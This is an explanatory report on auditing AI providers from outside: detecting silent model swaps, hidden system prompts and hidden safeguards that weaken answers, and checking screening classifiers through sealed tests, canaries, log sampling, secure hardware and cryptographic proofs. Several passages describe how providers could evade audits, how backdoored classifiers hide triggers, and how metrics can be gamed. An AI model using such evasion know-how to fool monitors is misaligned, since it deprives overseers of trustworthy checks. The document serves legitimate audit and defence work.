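Anthropic backed down within two days and apologized, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". It planned to give these requests the same visible fallback as requests about cybersecurity and biology (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred that Anthropic drop the restriction altogether.

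On June 11, Anthropic replaced the description in the system card and recorded the change in a changelog. The original wording now survives mainly in quotations, so auditors who rely on a provider's documents should save dated copies. The revised card adds that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, which an attentive user might have noticed. The model also showed signs of apparent distress during these failures, but Anthropic reports that the launched version did not increase such signs.

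### When the provider misses its own fault

Accidental problems at Anthropic show that even a provider with full access to its systems can struggle to find a change that makes answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that a bug introduced on August 5, 2025 sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, and that a later change in how the company balanced traffic made the problem grow. InfoQ (2025) reports that the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. Two more bugs overlapped with it, so some users had bad results while others saw nothing wrong.

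Anthropic's own tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Willison quoted the company as admitting that its privacy controls had slowed the investigation, since engineers could not freely read the conversations that had gone wrong.

The second problem began on April 16, 2026, when Anthropic told its models in Claude Code to keep the text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After users complained of worse results, the company removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company wrote that it had at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation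 in user feedback.

The episode gives a realistic size for the effect of a single hidden instruction and suggests that many audits would miss an effect of that size.

### Reading the metadata

The easiest evidence of a switch to collect is the data returned with an answer, such as the model's name and the number of tokens processed. The Codex subscriber detected the switch from the name alone. If a service accurately reports which model answered and reroutes 1% of requests, an auditor who sends about 300 requests has a 95% chance of catching at least one rerouted answer. If it reroutes 0.03%, the auditor needs about 10,000 requests for the same chance.

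Token counts can help when the model name never changes. Each model family splits text into tokens differently, so the same prompt can be 40 tokens for one model and 46 for another. An auditor can record the counts for a few fixed prompts, then send the same prompts later and compare. Adding the same hidden instruction to every prompt raises every count by the same amount, while switching to a different model family changes the counts by amounts that vary from prompt to prompt.

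*Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) tested this by simulating a downgrade. The model behind an endpoint (the address to which a customer sends requests) was switched from GLM-5.3 to GPT-4o-mini, while the endpoint's label stayed the same. Before the switch, the token counts for all five test prompts matched the reference exactly. Afterward, they differed from the reference, ranging from 7 tokens below it to 23 above.

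*AgentProv* (2026) applied the same kind of check to 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, and found that 44% departed from the model maker's official format for assembling a conversation. Some of these inserted hidden system prompts. A departure from the format isn't necessarily harmful, but the result shows that companies reselling open models often change what the model reads.

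Token counts may not reveal that a provider has swapped a model for a smaller one from the same family, because both can split text identically. The provider also writes the metadata, so a dishonest one can report the token count and model name that the customer expects. Steering vectors and fine-tuning don't alter the prompt, so Fable 5's original safeguard could have acted without changing the number of input tokens.

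### Comparing the text of two endpoints

The text of the answers is harder to fake. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), the auditor sends the same prompts many times to the suspect endpoint and to a trusted reference, then tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

One common way to compare two sets of answers is to calculate

D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

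where S is the average similarity between two answers drawn from the named endpoints. If A and B produce the same mix of answers, D is about zero. Suppose an auditor asks both for a random digit, and counts two answers as similar only if they match. Endpoint A answers 7 in 80% of cases and 3 in the rest, while B gives each half the time. Then S(A, A) is 0.68, and S(B, B) and S(A, B) are both 0.50, so D is 0.18. To see whether chance could explain that, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by as much.

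Partial rerouting is much harder to detect. If the provider swaps the model on only one request in ten, the gap between the two mixes of answers shrinks to a tenth. D scales with the square of the gap, so it falls from 0.18 to 0.0018, and the auditor needs roughly a hundred times as many answers.

Newer methods need fewer tokens to detect a change that affects every request. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares the first tokens of short answers and needs at most a few hundred output tokens for each audit. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probability that the model assigned to each possible token, which carries more information than the chosen token. The method needs only a one-token prompt and a one-token reply. However, only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints its tests could reach return those probabilities.

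*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) gets similar sensitivity from ordinary text by looking for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. It sends them at a low temperature, a setting that makes the model favor its top choice more strongly. If two tokens' scores differ by g, the leading one beats the other with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

where T is the temperature. At the ordinary setting of T = 1, a tiny change that moves g from +0.01 to −0.01 lowers the leading token's probability from 50.25% to 49.75%, which nobody would notice. At T = 0.01, the same change lowers it from 73% to 27%. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best one that reads only text, and near-ties turned out to be easy to find on most commercial models. An auditor can use it only where the service lets customers set the temperature.

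### What a difference in text means

These tests can be too sensitive for some purposes. When *AgentProv* added a one-token blank space to the system prompt, Model Equality Testing reported a difference on three of five models, although the weights had not changed. *AgentProv*'s own test examines how a model uses tools instead of its wording. It raised no false alarms for the blank space or a one-line instruction, and one for a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Because it is less sensitive to added text, it better suits an auditor checking whether a reseller swapped the model. Finding hidden prompt changes requires the more sensitive test, though that test can't distinguish a harmful instruction from a blank space.

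Differences in hardware and settings might also lead a customer to wrongly accuse a service of swapping models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared the open model Qwen3-8B on a local computer with a model of the same name on a commercial service. Asked for a digit, the local copy gave the same answer 120 times in a row, while the service gave 11 different answers in 100 tries. With eight answers per prompt, the test distinguished the two almost perfectly. The local copy used compressed weights and considered only the most likely tokens, which made its answers much less varied.

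Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested resellers that claim to offer well-known models. It found that the models one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers distinguishable from those of OpenAI's own service. It warns that a pass covers only the prompts in the sample.

A more basic problem is finding a trustworthy copy of the model to compare against. *One Token Is Enough* assumes the auditor has one, such as the developer's own API. This works for checking resellers, but in all three cases above the developer itself ran the hidden layer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses a copy on the auditor's own computer. The auditor generates many answers with it and ranks the API's answer among them. If the models match, the ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest over many prompts. Because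 the method needs a local copy, it works only for models whose weights anyone can download, which excludes Claude and the GPT models behind ChatGPT. For those, an outsider can compare the service only with its own earlier answers or with the same model on another platform.

A provider that knows the audit prompts can also evade the audit. *One Token Is Enough* considers providers that recognize published audit prompts and answer only those with the genuine model. A layer that reacts only to certain topics can escape detection unintentionally. Monitoring prompts about random digits would not trigger a safeguard that acts only on requests about training large models, so Fable 5 could have passed every such check while the safeguard was on.

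### Identifying an added instruction or a known filter

An auditor can look for one particular kind of change instead of asking whether anything has changed. In *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) start with systems whose hidden property they know. They send the same questions to each system, measure how far apart the answers are, and train a classifier on those distances. One of their three auditing tasks was to find systems that a hidden instruction had biased toward persuading users.

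The difficulty is asking questions that reveal the property. If a share ρ of possible questions reveals nothing about it, the chance that m random questions all miss it is ρᵐ. For a property that shows up in a single way, Helm and colleagues' bound limits the chance of failure to 5% with 36 questions when ρ is 90%, provided the auditor has enough example systems. When ρ is 99.9%, it takes about 3,700 questions. To run this kind of test on Fable 5, the auditor would also need versions of Fable with and without the hidden safeguard, which only Anthropic could have supplied.

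Known filters are easier to recognize, because many developers use the same few open-source ones. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider could tell if an application used WildGuard or one of three versions of Meta's Llama Guard. They built 22 chat systems on two main models, some with one of these filters on the user's input, some with a different filter and some with none. Their method compares how often an application refuses with how often the candidate filter would, and it identified the input filter correctly in every case.

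An auditor who identifies a filter can download a copy and run millions of harmless prompts through it at little cost, without sending them to the live service. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed slur in Chance and Chang's test, so an auditor who found it in front of a chatbot would have reason to ask people who use reclaimed slurs about false refusals. Results from the copy could be wrong for the live service if the developer had retrained the filter or changed its cutoff. Yang and colleagues point out that attackers can also use knowledge of which filter is in place. The identification method requires a copy of each candidate filter, so it can't identify classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI keep private.

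### How many tasks reveal a weaker answer

If a provider hides weakened answers and its metadata shows nothing, an auditor can still grade the answers and see whether the service has become worse. Suppose Fable passes 60% of a set of programming tasks normally and 50% when a safeguard weakens it. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the drop, each arm of the test (with and without the safeguard) needs about

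n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

tasks, where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. Here n is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385.

This assumes that the safeguard weakens every task in the second arm. If it weakens only one task in ten, the average pass rate falls only from 60% to 59%, and the auditor needs about 38,000 tasks in each arm. The costs below use Fortuin and Fernandez's average of $1.25 per agent task.

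| Share of tasks weakened | Average pass rate | Tasks in each arm | Cost of both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 385 | About $1,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 55% | 1,500 | About $4,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 59% | 38,000 | About $95,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 59.9% | 3.8 million | About $9 million |
| 3 in 10,000 | 59.997% | 4.2 billion | About $10 billion |

The last row matches Anthropic's 0.03% estimate for Fable 5's hidden safeguard. While the safeguard was hidden, an outsider testing a random sample of ordinary tasks could never have found it. Once Anthropic made it visible, that outsider could expect to see it act at least once in about 10,000 requests.

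The people whose work the safeguard affected had a better chance of detecting it. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organizations, and those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, then about 30% of their requests were weakened. Their average pass rate would fall by 3 percentage points, which takes about 4,200 tasks in each arm to detect. Detecting the effect of the instruction that Anthropic withdrew from Claude Code in April would take about as many, if the 3% drop it caused means 3 percentage points from a similar starting level. That is a large experiment, but an AI laboratory could afford it.

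Knowing what the safeguard targets helps an auditor far more than a bigger budget. An auditor who sends only requests about building training systems needs 385 tasks in each arm, as in the first row. Running the same tasks through both arms reduces the number further, to about 155 if the two arms' results differ on a fifth of the tasks.

The auditor also needs a comparison group that the safeguard doesn't affect, and a customer often has none. A customer can compare topics instead. If Fable beats Opus by 10 points on ordinary programming but only ties with it on training systems, something may be weakening Fable on that topic, or Fable may be less of an improvement there. This comparison uses four groups instead of two, and each group needs twice as many tasks, so the total rises from 770 tasks to about 3,000.

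### The cost of finding each kind of change

An auditor who suspects a hidden layer should therefore check the response data first and grade answers only if cheaper methods fail. The costs below assume that the provider isn't trying to fool the auditor.

| Hidden change | Evidence to collect | Rough cost | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting that the response data records | The answering model's name | 300 requests for a 1% rerouting rate | The provider may stop reporting the name |
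| A model from another family under the old name | Token counts on fixed prompts | About five prompts, repeated | Models in one family may give the same counts |
| A reseller's altered or substituted model | Comparison of texts with a trusted copy | A few hundred output tokens | Different settings can look like a substitution |
| An instruction added to every prompt | Token counts, then comparison of texts | A few prompts to some hundreds of answers | The test doesn't show whether the instruction does harm |
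| A known open-source filter | Its pattern of refusals | Dozens of prompts for each candidate | Private filters can't be candidates |
| Weaker answers on a known topic | Graded tasks on that topic | About $1,000 for a 10-point drop | The auditor needs a version without the safeguard |
| Weaker answers on a rare, unknown topic | Graded tasks from ordinary use | $95,000 if one task in ten is weaker, billions at 0.03% | Only the provider is likely to know where to look |

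## How could a provider's own figures be checked without opening its systems?

Test prompts sent from an ordinary account can't show what share of real attacks the screening layer catches, how live traffic divides among subjects, or whether the provider treats the test account like any other customer's. Providers hold the evidence on all three, and outsiders need ways to check it without the provider handing over its classifier or millions of private conversations.

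### Is black-box access enough?

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is too little. Such an auditor can't study a service's input and output filters separately from the model. The results depend on which prompts the auditor thinks of, and a developer who knows the test can correct the answers to those prompts without fixing the underlying flaw. Without added assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave on untried inputs.

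That last point matters much more for recall than for false refusals. A random sample of ordinary prompts can put an upper bound on the false refusal rate. But attackers search for prompts that work, so a test that finds none is weak evidence that none exist.

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union on a draft of its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. The claim is partly right for a classifier, since an auditor could learn almost nothing about a neural network's error rate from its source code, but could learn a good deal by running the trained model.

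Goyal and colleagues gave a more careful reply by testing how far more queries and computing power can make up for less access. Besides the small classifiers, they trained auditors to tell lies from honest replies in the output of four large open models. Seeing a model's first hidden layer helped a lot, but seeing more layers added little. When the lies were of a kind the auditor hadn't been trained on, deeper access didn't always help, but a larger auditor did. Access therefore had diminishing returns, at least on this task. That is little help to black-box auditors, because customers of Claude or ChatGPT can't see even one hidden layer.

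An auditor with access to a classifier's internals can sometimes use proof instead of sampling. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) examined three classifiers for toxic text by calculating exactly whether every point in a region representing harmful content scores above the cutoff. In every configuration tested, the region contained points that the classifier would let through. Some of these gaps may be harmless, because a point need not match any sentence a person could type.

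Full access to the main model would still leave much unchecked because, as Neumann and Singh point out, the components around a model can stay closed even when its weights are public. A provider's own staff don't see everything either, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), because users and outside researchers often observe behavior that controlled tests miss. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outsiders currently depend on the developer's discretion even for basic access and rarely get more.

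Several methods ask the provider for less than full access. None of them answers every question.

| Method | What the auditor sends | What the provider reveals | What it establishes | What the auditor must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-only endpoint | Labeled prompts | A verdict on each | Recall and false-positive rate on those prompts | The live service uses the same classifier and cutoff |
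| Sealed test set | Prompts the provider hasn't seen | Totals, or verdicts on a secret subset | The same rates, without advance preparation | The provider ran its real classifier |
| Log sampling | Random positions in the log | The requests and decisions there | Precision, and a ceiling on misses | The log is complete |
| Data donation | Nothing; users send their own records | Each user's history | What happened to the donors | The records are accurate and the donors typical |
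| Published hash | Nothing | A short fingerprint of the classifier | Whether a file has changed since a given date | The service runs that file |
| Secure hardware | A request or a test set | A signed record of the program that ran | Which program handled which input | The hardware's maker |
| Cryptographic proof | A request or a test set | A proof attached to the result | A fixed model produced the result | The fixed model is a good one |

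### A test endpoint for the classifier alone

The provider could let auditors send prompts straight to the screening layer and get back only its verdict. Auditors would then not have to work out whether the classifier or the main model refused a request. They could also measure recall on their own collection of harmful requests, since no model would answer them.

Some designs make this awkward. To test an exchange classifier, the auditor would have to supply answers as well as questions. To test a probe, the provider would have to run the main model and return only the probe's verdict. Casper and colleagues describe a related proposal in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model they can fully access, and the provider then runs those tests on the real one.

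The endpoint might not behave like the service that people use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports this problem. An auditor can check by sending some of the same harmless prompts through the ordinary app, but this is slow. That study sent at most 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the services. At that pace, the 31,000 prompts needed to estimate a 0.05% flag rate would take 26 days. But a few hundred prompts from subjects with many flags would be enough to reveal a large difference.

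### Sealed tests and special treatment

In the simplest sealed test, the auditor keeps a set of labeled prompts secret until the day of the test. The provider then runs them and reports the totals. Once the provider has seen the prompts, it can tune its classifier to them, so the auditor needs a fresh set each time. A dishonest provider could also change the results.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta as a company that gave its regulators special treatment. Meta offers a searchable library of the ads on its platforms. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found. This made the library look cleaner to the regulators and saved Meta the cost of checking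 its advertisers systematically.

A provider can cheat an audit by altering very few answers. Suppose an auditor sends 200 prompts in each of two dialects, compares the flag rates, and finds a gap one percentage point above the permitted limit. Changing one verdict moves one group's rate by 1/200, or half a point, so the provider could pass by changing only two of the 400 verdicts.

The auditor's defense is to include canaries, prompts whose real verdict the auditor already knows because someone sent them from an ordinary account. The chance of catching the provider is

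1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

where m is the number of altered verdicts, n the number of prompts, k the number of canaries, and q the chance that the provider fails to recognize a canary. With two altered verdicts in 400, five canaries and q at 0.8, the chance is only 2%.

Godinot and colleagues improve the odds by hiding which prompts count:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of prompts, say 2,000.
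2. The provider runs its classifier on all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the verdicts, which prevents it from changing them later.
3. The auditor retrieves the verdicts on a random 400 through private information retrieval, a technique for fetching an entry from a database without its owner learning which one.

The provider now has to alter verdicts across the whole set. By Godinot and colleagues' formula, altering 220 of the 2,000 gives the provider a 95% chance of passing, and five canaries would catch it 37% of the time. This overstates the chance of detection, because the formula gives a sufficient number of changes, not the smallest. A normal approximation suggests that about 85 would be enough, which lowers the chance of detection to about 16%, still eight times as high as 2%.

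In calculations for three real datasets, hiding the selection often roughly doubled the chance of detection. But for a hate-speech collection in which the smallest group made up 8% of the texts, it stayed very small even with 50 canaries. Computing time is not an obstacle, since each retrieval from a database of about 122 kibibytes, enough to hold a million yes-or-no verdicts, took around a thousandth of a second.

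The provider could still run a more lenient classifier on the entire set. Canaries can expose this too, because the live service's verdicts won't always match the lenient classifier's. If the lenient version changes 5% of verdicts, 60 canaries that the provider can't recognize have a 95% chance of including at least one mismatch. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) assumes a stronger opponent, a platform that can detect every audit query. It gives the auditor prior knowledge to test the answers against. Knowing the correct answers helps less with false refusals, because a cheating provider will correctly let harmless prompts through during the audit, so the auditor has to know what ordinary users get.

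An auditor can test whether the audit account gets special treatment by sending the same harmless prompts from that declared account and from volunteers' accounts. If six prompts are blocked only for the volunteers and none only for the auditor, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It could still come from extra checks on the volunteers' accounts, so the volunteers should have unremarkable histories and send only a few prompts each.

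Keeping test prompts secret doesn't help if none of them exposes the flaw. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) studies classifiers that someone has secretly trained to give a chosen verdict whenever a hidden trigger appears in the text. If no test prompt contains the trigger, the classifier can appear to work normally. The paper's detection method compares the classifier's short written explanation of its verdict with the input, so it can't be used on a screening layer that returns only a verdict.

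A provider can also do well on a metric without reducing harm. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) shows how a platform can improve a published safety score by switching among variants that mean the same thing. It proposes scoring each group of equivalent items by the worst one. In a sealed test, the auditor would include several wordings of each harmful request and count the request as caught only if the classifier flags every wording.

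### Reading a random sample of the logs

To measure how a classifier does on real traffic, independent reviewers have to read some real requests, both flagged and unflagged. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests in a month, with these invented but hidden totals:

| | Requests | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Not flagged | 9,990,000 | 1,000 |

Precision is 30% and recall is 75%. Reviewers read a random sample of 500 flagged requests and find about 150 harmful ones, so they estimate precision at 30%, give or take four percentage points. That is accurate enough for most purposes.

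They also read 5,000 unflagged requests, ten times as many. A sample this size contains half a harmful request on average and has about a 61% chance of containing none. If the reviewers find none, the true share could still be as high as 3 in 5,000, or about 6,000 missed requests, so the recall could be anywhere from 33% to 100%. If they find one, their best estimate is 2,000 missed requests and a recall of 60%, but the 95% interval runs from 21% to 98%, so neither result is of much use.

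Reviewers would have to read about 150,000 unflagged requests to find 15 harmful ones, which would take 5,000 hours at two minutes each. Sampling more heavily where misses are likely saves some of that time. For example, if the service uses a cascade and most misses are requests that the second check wrongly cleared, reviewers could sample more heavily from the requests that the probe escalated and the second check cleared. Anthropic's probe escalated 5.5% of requests in shadow deployment.

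| Unflagged requests | Number | Harmful | Expected finds in 5,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated, then cleared | 540,000 | 900 | 8.3 |
| Never escalated | 9,450,000 | 100 | 0.05 |

If reviewers find eight harmful requests in a sample of the first group, they can estimate that the whole group contains between about 370 and 1,700. This measures one kind of miss. Reviewers still see almost nothing of the second group, which probably contains the best-disguised attacks. Red-teaming is a better way to look for those.

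Reviewers' mistakes distort the estimate of recall more than the estimate of precision. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless request in 1,000 as harmful, they will report five misses in the sample that don't exist. Scaled up, those five suggest 10,000 missed requests and a recall of 23%. A second group of reviewers should therefore recheck every apparent miss, which takes little work because there are so few.

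The auditor also has to trust that the sample is random and the log is complete. If the provider publishes a fingerprint of the whole log before the auditor announces which positions to open, the provider can't swap entries once it knows which ones reviewers will read. Volunteers can help check that the log is complete by asking for proof that it contains requests they sent. If the provider had left out 1% of requests at random, checking 300 of the volunteers' requests would reveal an omission 95% of the time.

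### CorrectGuard, for logs that nobody may read

Some business customers have contracts that forbid staff from reading their data. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) describes a method developed at Microsoft for checking a guardrail, or screening layer, in that situation. A separate model receives each request and the guardrail's decision, and estimates the probability that the decision was correct. This model is trained entirely on public examples with known labels, and people never see the customers' requests.

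Faulkner and colleagues tested the method on 13 public datasets of harmful content, attacks on AI systems and harmless requests, with up to 6,000 examples from each. They tested on each dataset in turn after training on the other 12, to simulate the move from test data to unfamiliar live traffic. They used three open guardrails in place of commercial ones. The simplest baseline is an evaluator that accepts every guardrail decision as correct, since its accuracy equals the guardrail's.

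| Guardrail | Accuracy if the evaluator trusts every decision | Best GPT-5.4 evaluator | Evaluator that sees only scrambled fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% | 72% |

The GPT-5.4 evaluators read the text of each request, working from instructions and ten labeled examples. For customers who forbid even a model from reading their requests, the researchers removed personal details, converted the text into 3,072 numbers, kept only each number's sign, and added noise, which left very little of the signal.

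Among the evaluators that gave probabilities, even the best had an average gap of 21 percentage points between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, so a provider can't add up the probabilities to get the guardrail's accuracy on live traffic. That gap is more than 400 times a flag rate of 0.05%.

The evaluators were better at ranking decisions by how likely they were to be wrong. With the best rankings, a provider could keep 24% to 36% of a guardrail's decisions, depending on the guardrail, with at most 10% of the kept decisions wrong. Where reviewers are allowed to read logs, they could use such a ranking to read more of the decisions that look doubtful.

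Even this may work less well on live traffic. The guardrails missed about half of the harmful examples in these datasets, so there were many errors to find. Two of the GPT-5.4 evaluators improved on Granite Guardian's accuracy in 11 of the 13 datasets. One of the two exceptions was OpenOrca, the only dataset with no harmful requests and so the closest to ordinary use.

### Records that users donate

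Users can give auditors their own records without the provider's cooperation in the audit. People covered by the EU's data protection law can request a copy of their personal data. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 ChatGPT users who requested their data and donated it. The collection holds 138,000 conversations containing 825,000 prompt-and-reply pairs. Participants each earned $5 for their conversations and up to $7 more for a survey and other files, so the payments totaled at most $3,600.

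The records include the name of the model used for each message. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), which draws on the same collection, also lists the status of each response. Both projects studied other questions, but a researcher could use these fields to count how often ChatGPT's safety router changed the model. OpenAI began testing the router in September 2025, and the donated conversations run to January 2026.

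At a flag rate of 0.05%, 825,000 turns would include about 400 flags, many more than most outsiders could afford to find by sending prompts. But the turns come from only 300 people, and flags cluster by user. With a correlation of 0.01 between turns from the same person, the collection would estimate the flag rate about as precisely as 29,000 independent turns.

The donors weren't typical users either. They needed at least 100 conversations over 90 days, 61% were men, and all came through a website for paid research participants. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) began with 553 transcripts donated by users of companion chatbots and kept only 145 after removing short conversations and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. Donors also choose what to share, and people who tried to get help with a weapon are unlikely to volunteer their logs, so donation can help measure false refusals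 and rerouting but not recall.

### Fixing the version with a hash

A provider can make changes to its classifier detectable by publishing a hash of it, a short fingerprint like the one it would use to show that a log hasn't been altered. Changing a single weight, rule or cutoff produces a completely different hash. If the provider later shows the classifier to an auditor or a court, they can recompute the hash and confirm that this is the same version the provider had when it published the hash. The hash reveals nothing useful about the classifier as long as the provider mixes in a secret random number, which stops outsiders from guessing short items such as the cutoff.

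A hash doesn't prove that the live service runs the file, or that the provider chose the file fairly. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) describes two ways a developer can manipulate a model before an audit. The developer can edit the parameters by hand, which an auditor won't detect by querying the model but will detect by inspecting the code and training data. Or the developer can train many models honestly and keep the one that suits it. An auditor who inspects the code and data will then find nothing wrong, because they reproduce the chosen model exactly.

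Suppose a provider trains 20 classifiers that all have a true recall of 90% and tests each on the same 1,000 harmful prompts. If their chance errors are independent, the best of them will score nearly 92%. The provider could truthfully publish that score, even though it overstates the classifier's true recall. *Adversarial Multiplicity* suggests that developers register their plan for choosing a model in advance, so that an auditor with the code and data can check whether they followed it.

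### Hardware that signs for what it ran

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs inside. The hardware hashes the program it loads and signs a statement containing that hash. Anyone can check the signature with a key from the hardware's maker or the cloud company.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for developers to show that a named open-source guardrail has run. A public program containing the guardrail starts inside a hardware-isolated environment, and the developer's private agent loads into it afterward. For each reply, the hardware signs a statement that covers the program, the user's message and the reply. The check rejected all 210 simulated attempts to cheat by altering the guardrail, the statement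 or the reply.

The system took about 34% longer to respond than one without the secure hardware. It needed a server that costs $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104. That is 18.5 times as much, but still only about $1,700 a year instead of $91.

Jin and colleagues warn that the result does not prove safety. In their own tests, the guardrail Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of its flags were wrong. The guardrail also ran on an outside company's servers, so the signed statement shows that the program called that service but not which model answered. Because the guardrail has to be public, a dishonest developer can practice getting past it.

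Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used secure hardware to test a model without the auditor or the provider seeing the other's material. The auditor sends in an encrypted test set and the provider an encrypted model. The hardware runs the test, then publishes the result in a public log with hashes of the model and the test. Users who later connect to the model through the same kind of hardware can confirm that it is the audited one, which they could not do with a hash alone.

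Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same processors without the protection and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), so the protected version cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Processing 200 tokens for each of 10,000 test prompts would cost about $116 and take one machine nearly 13 days. The researchers expect the overhead to fall to about fivefold with GPUs that support the protection.

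Testing inside protected hardware suits a separate classifier of a few billion parameters better than a probe, which would require the provider to put the whole main model inside the hardware. Users also have to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have broken some of these protections. Running the test on several makers' hardware makes a false result harder to produce, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the test set.

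### Proofs that a fixed model gave the answer

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a hardware maker. The provider first publishes a commitment to its classifier's weights, a fingerprint that binds the provider to them. With each verdict, it supplies a proof that those weights produced that result from that request. Neither the commitment nor the proof reveals the weights, and checking a proof takes between a few milliseconds and a few seconds.

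In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) describe how a provider can rewrite its model's calculation as a very large set of equations and prove that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. A neural network's calculation consists mostly of long sums. A method called sumcheck verifies a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30. In each round the checker sends a random challenge, and a provider making a false claim will almost certainly fail at least one.

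Checking is cheap, but producing the proof is slow.

| System | What it proves | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Not given |
| zkLLMPoT | The main operations in a 512-token audit of a 13-billion-parameter model | 131 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |
| FlashProve-Next | Spot checks on a 0.6-billion-parameter model | 450 seconds | About 0.01 seconds |

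Screening suits these proofs better than chat does because a classifier reaches a verdict in only one pass. At zkLLM's speed, one GPU would need about 51 days to prove the verdicts on the 5,500 requests in the log sample if each request were 2,048 tokens long. Proving 10 million such verdicts a day would take about 93,000 GPUs. Xia and colleagues also list a company's claim of 53 tokens a second for a larger model. That is about 20 times as fast as zkLLM, but the two are hard to compare because their methods differ.

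The second system, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), fits audits most closely. It proves that a committed model reaches a claimed result on inputs the auditor chooses, and the same method can be used for fairness and safety audits. A provider could use something like it to prove its classifier's recall on a test set without revealing the weights. The published timings come from synthetic inputs.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to cover a whole commercial service. The provider commits once to its weights, hidden prompts and rules for choosing words, then attaches a proof to each response. To save time, the proof covers only randomly chosen parts of the computation. If half of a computation is wrong, the chance that 105 random checks all miss the errors is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A dishonest provider could retry until the checks missed the errors, but even 2⁶⁴ attempts would give it only a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of success, less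 than one in a trillion.

At those settings, the provider could also skip just under half the work on every response and still pass. Lowering the limit to a tenth makes proofs about 6.6 times as costly. The proofs would catch a provider that rerouted whole requests to a cheaper model. But they wouldn't show users what the hidden prompts contain, so a provider that committed to a harmful instruction from the start could truthfully prove that it had followed that instruction. The first version also leaves out separate classifiers, though Song notes that a provider could make separate commitments to cover them.

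A valid proof doesn't show whether the verdict was right. Biswas and colleagues add that it doesn't guard against a dishonest auditor who feeds false data into the calculation.

### Privacy and the filter's boundary

The main objection to log sampling is that users didn't agree to let strangers read their conversations. This is serious because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and removing names doesn't always hide who is speaking. But providers already use some of this material themselves. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of 28 documents from six chatbot developers, found that Amazon, Google and OpenAI say they may train on files users upload. OpenAI has also built tests of its monitors from real conversations. Independent reviewers add to the risk, but a provider could reduce it by having only a few of them read the logs, on its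 premises and with names removed.

An AI reviewer could reduce the risk further. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a system in which a language model inside secure hardware reads the private data, and an outside auditor can ask it roughly 40 questions. It can reply only true, false, unsure or error. Each reply carries at most two bits, so a whole session reveals at most about 80 bits. Reporting the number of harmful requests in a sample of 500 takes only nine bits, which leaves plenty of room for an audit's main results.

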